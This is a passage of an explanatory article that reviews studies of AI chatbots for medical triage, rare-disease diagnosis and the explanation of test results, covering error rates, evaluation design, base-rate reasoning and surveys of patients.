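In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether an exam-style prompt could show how chatbots advise patients. They first tested five newer models on 17 scenarios of their own, which covered similar conditions. The models gave the right level of care in 63.6% of answers under the original exam-style rules and in 70.1% when they received natural messages and replied freely.

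The effect was much larger for asthma. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but all three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models got every attempt right in both formats.

The researchers then ran a closer replication, and the advantage of natural messages disappeared. They gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats and kept the medical facts the same:

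| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency column again covers only asthma and ketoacidosis. Two LLMs scored the free-text answers by matching each one to a level on the original scale. The scale had no level for "today", so the LLMs had to choose between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". They placed every answer they counted as undertriage in the "24–48 hours" category, but many of these told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the usual advice was to check blood sugar and ketones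 immediately, see someone that day and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.

The replication shows that the 51.6% figure depends heavily on asthma and is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. The doctor who checked a sample of the new answers did not agree that the asthma case needed emergency care. Changing the answer format can also make a similar rate appear or disappear. However, given the same prompt for asthma with measurements, the six newer models recommended the emergency department in all 12 attempts, while ChatGPT Health advised waiting up to 48 hours. The format can't explain that difference, which must come from the model, the product built around it or chance variation between answers.

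Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. Neither team let the patient send a second message, although 37% of the newer models' free-text answers to the rewritten cases included at least one question. It is therefore unknown how often ChatGPT Health undertriages emergencies when patients describe them in their own words and answer its questions. It is also unknown whether patients act in time on advice such as "go if your ketones are high".

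### Newer tests show errors in both directions

CARE-Bench, the test by Hua, Na and Ayubcha, treats asking a question as a possible right answer. The researchers rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and written consultations, and revealed the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right action was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

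Accuracy ranged from 32.7% to 52.0% without the instruction and from 46.1% to 63.9% with it. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

The models also differed in which kind of error they made more often, which a single accuracy score would not show. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases that didn't yet call for it. Gemini Pro did so in 14.6% of such cases but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

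These figures have their own weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and sorted the models' replies into categories. A medical trainee, rather than a panel of experienced doctors, reviewed the cases that needed clinical judgement. The researchers limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some recommendations.

Other 2026 tests found much less undertriage than the ChatGPT Health study:

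- Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots undertriaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and that 97.1% of all errors were too urgent. Each message contained every relevant fact and was typically over 500 words long, far more than most patients write.
- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 models 45 real descriptions from people who had asked for medical advice online. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 99% of errors were overtriage. Only two of the cases were emergencies, however.
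- Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested a health assistant made by their employer, Verily. It could question simulated patients before giving advice. It undertriaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent ones, missing the company's targets of under 5% and under 15%. It overtriaged only 11.0% of the cases in which that was possible.

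Even doctors often disagree about urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. In all these studies, therefore, some answers counted as errors are ones that another doctor would have accepted.

The older rule-based checkers also make mistakes. In a small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the NHS 111 online checker failed to send a patient with acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness, straight to an emergency department. ChatGPT and Gemini did, but both recommended more urgent care than a kidney infection needed.

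### When the important fact comes late

Patients often mention the most important symptom only after several messages. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their triage as patients reveal such facts. They gave six models emergency department conversations between a nurse and a patient, a few turns at a time, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at each stage.

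The models' ratings depended mainly on the opening exchange, in which the patient gave the main complaint. Deleting that exchange changed the models' performance at every later stage, while deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later messages when asked, but this information didn't improve their ratings.

Three clinicians rated 50 of the simulated conversations and usually waited for more information before deciding. Their agreement with the reference ratings was at least 0.887, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best model scored 0.295. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not solve the problem.

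Nurses asked the questions and took measurements in these conversations, so the result may not fully apply to a patient alone with a chatbot. A striking enough fact can change models' advice, as it did in the four vignettes described earlier when a patient with diabetes mentioned skipping insulin. Still, patients have good reason to put the most worrying symptom in their first message. If a worrying symptom appears later, they can start a new conversation with it.

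### Sex differences in triage advice

Auger and Scott found that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of simulated women with dangerous headaches and 7.3% of simulated men (odds ratio 3.2, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.1). GPT-5 mini also gave unsafe advice to more women (28.4%) than men (14.5%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The software generated different details for each simulated patient, so some of the gap between women and men could come from differences between their cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the patient's stated gender. In clear cases that needed prompt or emergency care, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for women and 16 of 112 for men.

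That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large one. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, which includes both no difference and the gap Auger and Scott reported. The evidence justifies larger tests with matched cases but doesn't establish that chatbots in general give women less safe advice. Still, a woman who gets a mild answer about severe symptoms has a further reason not to rely on it.

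### Prompts that change the advice

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, tried to improve triage with prompts based on how experienced people make decisions under uncertainty. One prompt told the model to consider whether the case resembled a typical one, recall the usual decision and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, the model was to change the decision and test it again.

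Across ten ChatGPT models, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.6%. Most of the gain came from cases suited to self-care, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8%. But the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test. The study used the same 45 cases as the comparison of 22 models. Only two of those cases were emergencies, so the study can't show whether reducing overtriage leads models to miss more emergencies.

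Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon a doctor should see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the highest scores in their study. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Patients can make the same distinction by asking "What is the worst this could be?" and "How soon would someone need to treat it?"

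Repeating a question until the answer is reassuring is risky because the patient could miss an emergency. Kopka, He and Feufel found that taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points, because most errors recommended more urgent care than was needed. But their test included only two emergencies, too few to show how often this method would miss real ones. If repeated answers disagree, the more urgent one is safer to follow until a clinician can advise.

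### What the error rates could mean for 1,000 users

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people asking a chatbot about symptoms, 20 have an emergency, 380 need an appointment and 600 can safely stay at home. At the rates reported for ChatGPT Health, the chatbot would undertriage about 10 of the 20 emergencies (51.6%) and advise about 389 of the 600 people who could stay at home to seek care they didn't need (64.8%). The overtriage rate is only about 13 percentage points higher, but there would be nearly 40 overtriaged people for every undertriaged emergency, because far more people in the group have minor illnesses than emergencies.

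These totals depend on which illnesses the users have. The expected number of missed emergencies would be zero if all 20 resembled the four classic ones in the study, and 17 or 18 if they all resembled the asthma case. Among the 600 people who could stay at home, about 206 would be overtriaged if they all supplied measurements and about 572 if none did. Most people at home have no laboratory results.

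Error rates measured on vignettes also may not hold for real patients, who may not act on the advice. Someone with chest pain may already be on the way to hospital, and someone told to see a doctor may wait in case the pain passes. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as those who used their usual sources, so the error rate of a model tested alone is a poor measure of its effect on people's decisions.

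A study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, tracked patients' intentions and actual care after they used an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. A dedicated assessment platform may work quite differently from a general chatbot, so we can't assume that chatbots would have the same effect.

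### What a safe answer contains

Advice can be medically sound and still leave a patient unsure what to do. Hua, Na and Ayubcha give the example of a person who told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. The reply began with advice to sit down, sip water and eat something, followed by more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance and then a list of common causes. The questions that would show which advice applied came only after that. For such a vague message, a safer reply would start with those questions and a brief warning about symptoms that need urgent care.

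Once the chatbot has enough information, it should give one clear action and a time limit, because "Get this checked soon" could mean this afternoon or next week. It should also list the warning signs that would change the advice, in terms the patient can check without medical training. For someone with a fever, pain in one side of the back and burning when they urinate, the answer might read: "See a doctor today. If you can't get an appointment by this evening, go to an urgent care centre. Go to an emergency department immediately if you become confused, start shaking uncontrollably or can't keep fluids down."

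If any of this is missing, the patient can ask, "What should I do, by what time, and what would make this an emergency?" The patient also has to be able to carry out the plan. Advice to go to hospital if ketones are high doesn't help someone without ketone strips unless it includes what to do when they can't test. Someone who can't test should go to the emergency department, which was the newer models' advice to the patient with suspected ketoacidosis.

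## Looking for a rare disease that could explain the symptoms

Some people see a doctor promptly but still have no explanation for their symptoms months or years later. They may then ask a chatbot whether a single rare disease could explain them all. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, put the average diagnostic delay for rare diseases at four to eight years. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, cite an estimate that 40% of initial diagnoses are wrong.

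### From symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis

The search usually starts with a dated history, followed by a list of candidate diseases, a finding or test that distinguishes between them, a referral and a confirmed result. A chatbot can help at every step, but the later steps depend on clinicians and laboratories.

Suppose a 34-year-old man has had burning pain in his hands and feet since he was nine, and it gets worse when he has a fever. He has never sweated much, and at 31 a routine test found protein in his urine. These facts may be spread across several doctors' notes, and each has common explanations. A timeline puts them together, along with other test results, treatments tried and illnesses in the family. A chatbot can build one from letters and reports, ask about gaps and supply medical terms for what the man describes. He should check the timeline against the originals, because the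 chatbot can omit a result or give it the wrong date.

The chatbot may be most useful for listing candidate diseases, since it can suggest some that none of his doctors has ever seen. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that patients can borrow. They asked for specific diseases rather than categories such as "mitochondrial disorders", with genetic and non-genetic causes in separate ranked lists. They also asked for the reasoning behind each suggestion and the next step to help confirm it or rule it out. A patient should ask for common causes too. For this man, the list might include diabetes, vitamin B12 deficiency and Fabry disease, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that breaks down certain fats.

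The next step is to tell the candidate diseases apart. Diabetes can cause both burning feet and protein in the urine, but a blood sugar test would reveal it, and it is an unlikely cause of pain that began 25 years ago. A blood test that measures the enzyme can usually show whether a man is likely to have Fabry disease. Women with the disease can have normal enzyme levels, so they need a genetic test. A chatbot can name these tests and explain which results would count against each disease, but it can't examine the man for the small dark red skin spots that Fabry disease often causes.

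He will usually need a doctor to order the test or refer him to a specialist, such as a clinical geneticist. A chatbot can condense the timeline to one page for the appointment and suggest specialist centres, though he should check the details on the centres' websites. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find such patients before anyone refers them, using LLMs to search a hospital's electronic records for people who may need genetic sequencing. Neither tool helps much if the patient can't get specialist care.

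Zhong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* that symptoms alone can't confirm most rare diseases. Confirming a genetic disease usually requires finding a disease-causing variant in the patient's DNA. Other diseases may require a tissue sample or an antibody test. Chimirri and colleagues report that genomic sequencing finds a diagnosis in only 25–50% of cases, so a negative result doesn't rule out a genetic disease. Sequencing can also produce hundreds of candidate variants, which specialists must compare with the symptoms. A chatbot can explain the terms in a sequencing report, but it may misread the result.

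### Why a disease that fits can still be unlikely

A disease may match the symptoms well and still be improbable because it is rare. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a pattern of symptoms appears in 90% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. The table shows how likely someone with these symptoms is to have the disease, in the general population and in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 50 has it.

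| | General population | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People in the example | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| People with the disease and the pattern | 90 | 90 |
| People with the pattern but not the disease | 9,999 | 49 |
| Chance that someone with the pattern has the disease | 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9% | 90 ÷ 139 = 65% |

By Bayes' theorem, if the base rate is *p*, the probability of disease given the pattern is 0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). The symptoms are equally strong evidence in both settings, but for each person with the disease, the clinic has far fewer people whose symptoms match for another reason.

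The general-population example roughly applies to someone who has been ill for a few weeks and is asking a chatbot for the first time. For every person in that example who has both the symptom pattern and the disease, about 111 have the pattern without the disease. So even if the chatbot is right that the disease fits the symptoms, the person's chance of having it is below 1%. The sensible next step is usually to check for common causes.

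Someone who remains undiagnosed after years of tests may be closer to the clinic example. A rare disease is more likely in such a patient because good tests have ruled out common causes, or because doctors have selected the patient for a specialist clinic. The years alone don't raise the probability much, and a person who has been ill for ten years without a basic blood test may still have a common disease. A chatbot therefore needs to know which tests the patient has had and what they showed.

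Describing a long history of dismissal by doctors is a poor substitute for that list. In tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, models were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the patient described such a history and claimed to have a rare condition. Many people with rare diseases really have been dismissed, so the patients with the best reason to bring up a rare disease may get the least critical answers.

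A further finding can change the probability sharply. Suppose another sign appears in 80% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, whether or not they have the first pattern. In the general-population group with the pattern, 72 people with the disease and about 200 without it would have the sign, so the probability rises from 0.9% to about 26%. In the clinic it rises from 65% to about 99%. It is therefore often most useful to ask which finding would distinguish a candidate disease from the others.

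These calculations concern one named disease. The thousands of rare diseases together affect roughly 4% or more of people, so the chance that a patient has *some* rare disease can be much higher than the chance of any particular one. All five diseases on a chatbot's list may be wrong even when the patient does have a rare disease. Such a patient may have a stronger case for seeing a geneticist than for demanding a test for the first disease on the list.

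The figures in real cases are also less exact than in the example. For a disease with only a few dozen published cases, nobody may know how many patients have a given symptom, or how often it occurs in people without the disease. A percentage from a chatbot may therefore be a rough guess.

### What the diagnostic studies gave the models

In four studies of LLMs on rare diseases, success rates ranged from 10.0% to 78.9%. The researchers used different patients, gave the models different information and counted different answers as correct.

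*Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used case records from a Chinese repository. It left out genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would give away the diagnosis, but kept the history, examination and routine laboratory results. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 in Five Thousand Rare Disease Cases* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2024) used published cases that experts had converted into standard medical terms, with an average of 16 terms per patient.

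Shyr and colleagues used intake summaries from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illnesses other doctors couldn't explain. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepRare, which uses an LLM to coordinate more than 40 specialised tools and sources of medical knowledge.

| Study | Cases | What counted as correct | Model's result | Comparison |
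|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | 152 case records | Right disease among five suggestions | 78.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 26.3% (one doctor) |
| Reese and colleagues | 5,267 published cases in standard terms | Right disease ranked first | 19.2% (GPT-4) | None |
| Shyr and colleagues | 90 intake summaries | Exact disease anywhere in the list | 13.3% (GPT-4o), 10.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.6% (past clinical review) |
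| Zhao and colleagues | 6,401 cases in all; this result used standard symptom terms | Right disease ranked first | 57% (DeepRare) | About 33% (next-best AI method) |

The 26.3% in the Chinese study is the score of one kidney specialist. Ao and colleagues recruited three, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The remaining doctor had to diagnose conditions far outside nephrology, including phenylketonuria and autoimmune encephalitis, so the result can't show that LLMs outperform doctors in general, or even specialists in the relevant diseases.

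The Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients were much harder to diagnose. They had been ill for a median of 7.6 years by the end of their evaluation, and half had developed symptoms before they were eight months old. GPT-4o named the exact disease for 12 of the 90 patients, Llama for nine, and the network's doctors for five by clinical review. Only GPT-4o's advantage over the doctors was statistically significant. GPT-4o's list was helpful for 21 patients if we also count cases where it identified the condition but not the genetic subtype.

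All 90 patients eventually received a diagnosis, so the study doesn't cover people whom the network couldn't diagnose. The models also received only a summary. For many of these patients, the deciding evidence may have come from later tests, whose results weren't yet available to the models.

### Why the success rates differ so much

Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems ranked the correct disease first 43.3% of the time, but results varied so widely that this average is a poor prediction for any one patient. Much of the variation seems to come from the choice of cases. Systems were right 52.0% of the time on a collection called RareBench and 21.7% of the time on the Phenopacket Store, the source of the cases in the GPT-4 study.

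More than half the diseases in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3% of those in RareBench. These shares are approximate because the researchers couldn't find the prevalence of every disease. Only 1.7% of the diseases in the Chinese study were that rare. Its cases included relatively familiar conditions, such as multiple sclerosis and Marfan syndrome.

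The scoring explains another part of the gap. In the Chinese study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy falls from 78.9% to 64.5% if the correct disease has to come first. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's accuracy rises from 19.2% to 32.5% if the correct disease can appear anywhere in its first ten suggestions. The form of the input seems to matter less than one might expect. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between results from standard terms and clinical text, though doctors or researchers had prepared both.

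Extra tools help considerably. The model underlying DeepRare ranked the right disease first in about 26% of cases when it worked alone, and in about 57% when it worked as part of DeepRare. Ordinary chatbots with web search have some of the same advantages, but not DeepRare's full set of databases and checks.

Software without an LLM can also outperform an LLM working alone. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs and an older program, Exomiser, on the same 5,213 cases. Exomiser, which compares a patient's coded symptoms with the known features of diseases, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best LLM, o1-preview. Several of the researchers helped develop Exomiser, but they scored the answers with software rather than by personal judgement.

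A model may also recall a diagnosis from a published case report in its training text rather than work it out. Nguyen and colleagues judged this a serious risk for 18 of the 19 results. The other result came from a collection of case reports from after 2022, on which models without extra tools ranked the right disease first only 16–20% of the time. The best such models scored 32–46% on RareBench, which has a similar share of extremely rare diseases. Recall could explain some of that difference, but the newer collection also had only one case per disease, which may have made it harder.

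Testing models on private records avoids most of this problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 158 unpublished hospital records. The best, o1-preview, included the right disease among ten suggestions 70.3% of the time, so memorised cases can't explain every good result. However, the records covered only nine diseases and often described scans or tissue samples, which patients early in their search may not have. All seven models did worse on four of the diseases, whose records contained fewer telltale terms.

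These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

### What DeepRare adds

DeepRare is an AI system that can read clinical notes, coded symptoms and genetic data. It searches for evidence, ranks possible diseases, checks its conclusions and then produces a report with references. Global Genes' *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) describes a comparison with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. The doctors could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the doctors. When five suggestions were allowed, DeepRare included the right disease in 78.5% of cases and the doctors in 65.6%.

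The doctors worked from lists of symptoms and couldn't question or examine patients, so the comparison leaves out much of what specialists do. Nguyen and colleagues report that DeepRare's accuracy ranged from 29% on rare-disease cases from a US hospital database to 73% on a collection that had several cases of each disease. With genetic data from two Chinese children's hospitals, it reached about 69%, compared with nearly 56% for Exomiser in one of the groups.

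Ten senior doctors checked DeepRare's references in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant. The errors included links to pages that didn't exist. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's first five suggestions. The most common problems were giving too much weight to symptoms that many diseases share and confusing diseases that look alike.

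DeepRare is available to clinicians as a web application, but nobody has yet shown that it shortens the search for a diagnosis. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) says its clinical impact "remains to be proven". Nguyen and colleagues found no study that followed patients forward in time to see whether any LLM-based system led to earlier diagnoses.

*Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* (Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) looked back at 93 cases to test whether Ada DX, a diagnostic program that predates today's LLMs, could have suggested the right disease sooner. In 50 of them, the right disease was among the program's five best matches before the date of the doctors' diagnosis. Employees of the company behind Ada DX took part in the study. The study shows when the program could have suggested the disease, but it doesn't show whether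 a doctor would have acted on the suggestion.

### Patients' own words

Most of these tests used descriptions that clinicians or researchers had prepared. *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (Flaharty, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten LLMs on genetic conditions, including cases in patients' own words. The researchers began with textbook-like questions about 63 conditions. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 90%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Large Language Models Are Less Accurate Analyzing Patient-Written Summaries*.

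The researchers then replaced medical terms with everyday language, and accuracy fell. *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that seven of the ten models still did better than Google searches. Finally, NIH patients described their own conditions in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The best model identified only 21% of these conditions and some as few as 1%, according to epocrates' *Patient narratives challenge AI's diagnostic capabilities* (2024).

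The models did better on standardised questions about the same conditions, so the diseases weren't the main obstacle. Those textbook-like questions listed only a few characteristic features, whereas a patient may write mostly about whatever causes the most trouble. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old, so the 21% shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of a current chatbot. The result still supports preparing a medical history with dates and asking the chatbot which characteristic features of each candidate disease are missing from the description.

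### Asking in other languages

Most medical literature is in English, which could make models less accurate in other languages. Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 4,917 rare-disease cases in ten languages. It ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English, and in 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6% (Dutch) of cases in the other languages. These figures exclude replies with no usable diagnosis, of which there were 247 in Japanese and one in English, so the true gap between those two languages was slightly wider.

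Experts had translated the medical terms, and the prompts asked for the diagnoses in English. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o could recognise a disease from accurate medical terms in another language, but not how well it would do so from a patient's informal account. All ten languages are well represented on the web, so the result may not apply to languages that are less common there.

The accuracy of smaller models can depend much more on the language used. Zhong and colleagues tested models on descriptions of 121 diseases from China's official list of rare diseases. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a personal computer, was right 67.8% of the time in English and 31.4% in Chinese. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was right 90.1% of the time in English and 80.2% in Chinese. A large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba did about equally well in both languages. Patients who can read more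 than one language can ask in each and compare the diseases suggested. Differences are a reason to check further, but agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

### What patients and families report

Blease and colleagues surveyed 41 patients and 74 parents or guardians between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these 115 people, 63 (54.8%) had used generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for matters related to a rare disease. Among those 63, 25 used it regularly, 21 used it occasionally and 17 had tried it once or twice.

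Twenty-eight respondents had asked AI for possible diagnoses. More had used it to explore treatments or clinical trials (53), ask about test results or clinical notes (37) or look for specialists or care centres (29). AI had influenced medical decisions for 37 respondents, ten of them strongly.

About 10% of respondents said that AI had contributed to a formal diagnosis. The abstract gives the number as 12, but the results table lists 11, of whom four called the contribution critical and seven somewhat helpful. Another 13 were unsure. Most respondents (93, or 80.9%) said AI had not noticeably shortened the search for a diagnosis, while eight said it had shortened it moderately and three significantly. Seven respondents (6.1%) reported harm or another negative outcome.

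These percentages are a poor measure of how well chatbots work, because they include the 52 people who had never used AI for this purpose. The 11 people who reported that AI contributed to their diagnosis are 9.6% of all respondents but 17.5% of the users. The date of diagnosis matters even more, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and only 22 respondents had received their diagnosis since 2023. If all 11 were among those 22, AI contributed to half of the recent diagnoses, but the published results don't show whether they were.

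The finding that 80.9% saw no shortening of the search isn't evidence that chatbots fail to shorten it. Ninety-three respondents were diagnosed before 2023, and most of them could not have used a chatbot during their search. Several parents wrote that they wished they had had one, which reflects how hard their search was rather than how much a chatbot would have helped.

The researchers also invited people through organisations for families affected by rare diseases, and nearly all respondents already had a diagnosis. People still searching for one, including those a chatbot had misdirected, had little chance of taking part. Respondents may also have been unusually interested in technology. Blease and colleagues cite a more representative US survey from early 2025, in which 38% of people in households affected by rare diseases had used AI to learn about a condition or treatment. Their own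 survey was done later, which could explain some of the difference.

Forty-five respondents considered AI health information less trustworthy than traditional sources, 33 considered it equally trustworthy and seven considered it more trustworthy. One described references to papers that didn't exist, with real-looking authors, titles and journals. Another thought AI gave information that was "popular, but not accurate", which is a particular concern when the correct diagnosis is a rare disease.

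A larger survey found similar caution. Bionews (2026), a company that runs news sites for people with rare diseases, asked 617 members of five patient communities how much they trusted AI health information compared with human sources. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was −0.76, up slightly from −0.84 the previous quarter. More than a third trusted AI "much less" than human sources.

Use of AI increased even though trust in it remained low. Among 321 respondents who used AI, the share who had asked it to explain laboratory or other test results rose from 37.7% to 47.0% in one quarter, and the share who had used it to find the best doctor rose from 12.1% to 22.4%. In written comments, respondents worried more about whether answers applied to their own disease than about AI in principle. Bionews, which has a commercial interest in its readers' trust, surveyed readers of its own human-written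 news sites, so respondents may be more sceptical of AI than other patients.

### When a chatbot suggests the diagnosis first

One patient in the survey by Blease and colleagues, aged between 45 and 54, entered past laboratory results and doctors' notes into ChatGPT, which named a disease. The patient later found a specialist who knew the disease and confirmed that ChatGPT was right. Yu and colleagues mention a news report of a similar case, in which a family used ChatGPT and clinical data from doctors to identify a rare neurological disease present from birth.

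The survey account shows that a chatbot can sometimes name a disease before a patient's doctors do. But it leaves out details that would help explain the success, including which disease the patient had, how many others ChatGPT suggested and how many times the patient asked. It also can't show whether the specialist would have made the diagnosis just as quickly without the suggestion.

Such stories can't provide a success rate because nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and failed. If a chatbot named the right disease for 1% of 100,000 undiagnosed people who asked, there would be 1,000 true success stories; at 20%, there would be 20,000. Ten stories in the news would fit either rate. People also have more reason to share a correct diagnosis than a wrong suggestion that a blood test ruled out.

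To estimate fairly how often chatbots suggest the right disease, researchers would have to enrol undiagnosed people before they consult a chatbot, save every suggestion and follow everyone for long enough to learn their diagnoses. A randomised comparison with people who search in their usual way could then show whether chatbots shorten the time to diagnosis.

### The cost of false leads

A wrong suggestion can frighten people. In the general-population example, 9,999 people without the disease would have symptoms that match it. If each asked a chatbot and saw the disease on the list, about 111 people would get a false alarm for every person who got a useful warning. The diagnostic studies didn't measure anxiety, so they can't show how many people would be distressed or for how long.

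The risk is probably greater for people with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness that reassurance relieves only briefly. They can keep asking a chatbot about new sensations or less likely diseases, and it will keep answering. Someone who notices this pattern could write down their remaining questions for one appointment and stop searching until they have a new symptom or test result. A new or worsening warning sign still needs prompt medical attention.

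False leads can also result in needless tests. Suppose all 10,089 people with the pattern take a test that detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive in 1% of people without the disease. The test would give about 89 true positives and about 100 false ones, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong. In the specialist clinic, the same test would give about 89 true positives and, on average, fewer than one false positive. A test that works well for selected patients can therefore mislead when many low-risk people take it because a chatbot suggested it.

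Some tests carry risks. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a scan may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. Pursuing the wrong rare disease can also delay treatment for the patient's actual condition.

A wrong suggestion can mislead the doctor too. Yu and colleagues asked 28 doctors to diagnose five cases each. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis, then saw ten suggestions from ChatGPT's o1 model, and finally saw its reasoning. The suggestions improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but made no significant difference for specialists. When the right disease was missing from the list, the doctors' accuracy often did not improve and sometimes fell.

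The study had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. It also used real hospital records rather than lists that patients had brought to an appointment. Still, a family doctor facing an unfamiliar disease is in much the same position as the less experienced doctors in the study, who had the most to gain from a good list. Patients can help the doctor form an independent view by presenting the dated history before the chatbot's suggestions.

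## Understanding test results, genetic reports and clinical notes

Explaining a test result differs from diagnosis because the facts are already in the report. The model mainly has to put them into plain words without adding or dropping any. For example, it could explain "no focal liver lesion" in a scan report as meaning that the radiologist saw no abnormal spot in the liver. Leaving out the "no" reverses the finding, and adding "so you don't have cancer" goes beyond it. A patient can catch both mistakes by comparing the explanation with the report, but can't check a suggested diagnosis this way.

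A chatbot is diagnosing again when it answers a patient who asks why a result is abnormal. It can tell her that her haemoglobin is 105 g/L, below the laboratory's range, by restating the report, but if it says she is anaemic because of heavy periods, it is guessing about the cause.

Patients often see results before a clinician has discussed them. US law requires hospitals to release records immediately, and UK patients can read many results in the NHS App. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, note that patients like to know their results before an appointment so they can prepare. But immediate release can mean a pregnant woman reads that her baby has died before anyone can tell her in person.

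### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, mainly for the clinicians who will take over. *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether patients understood these summaries better after GPT-4 had rewritten them. The study used real summaries about pneumonia, heart failure, diabetic ketoacidosis and stroke, with identifying details removed.

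The 553 participants were adult patients of Duke University's health system in the United States. Each read two original and two rewritten summaries, assigned at random. After each summary, they answered four multiple-choice questions about why the patient went into hospital, what happened there, which medicines the patient should take afterwards and why the patient needed to see a specialist.

| Average result | Original | Rewritten |
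|---|---|---|
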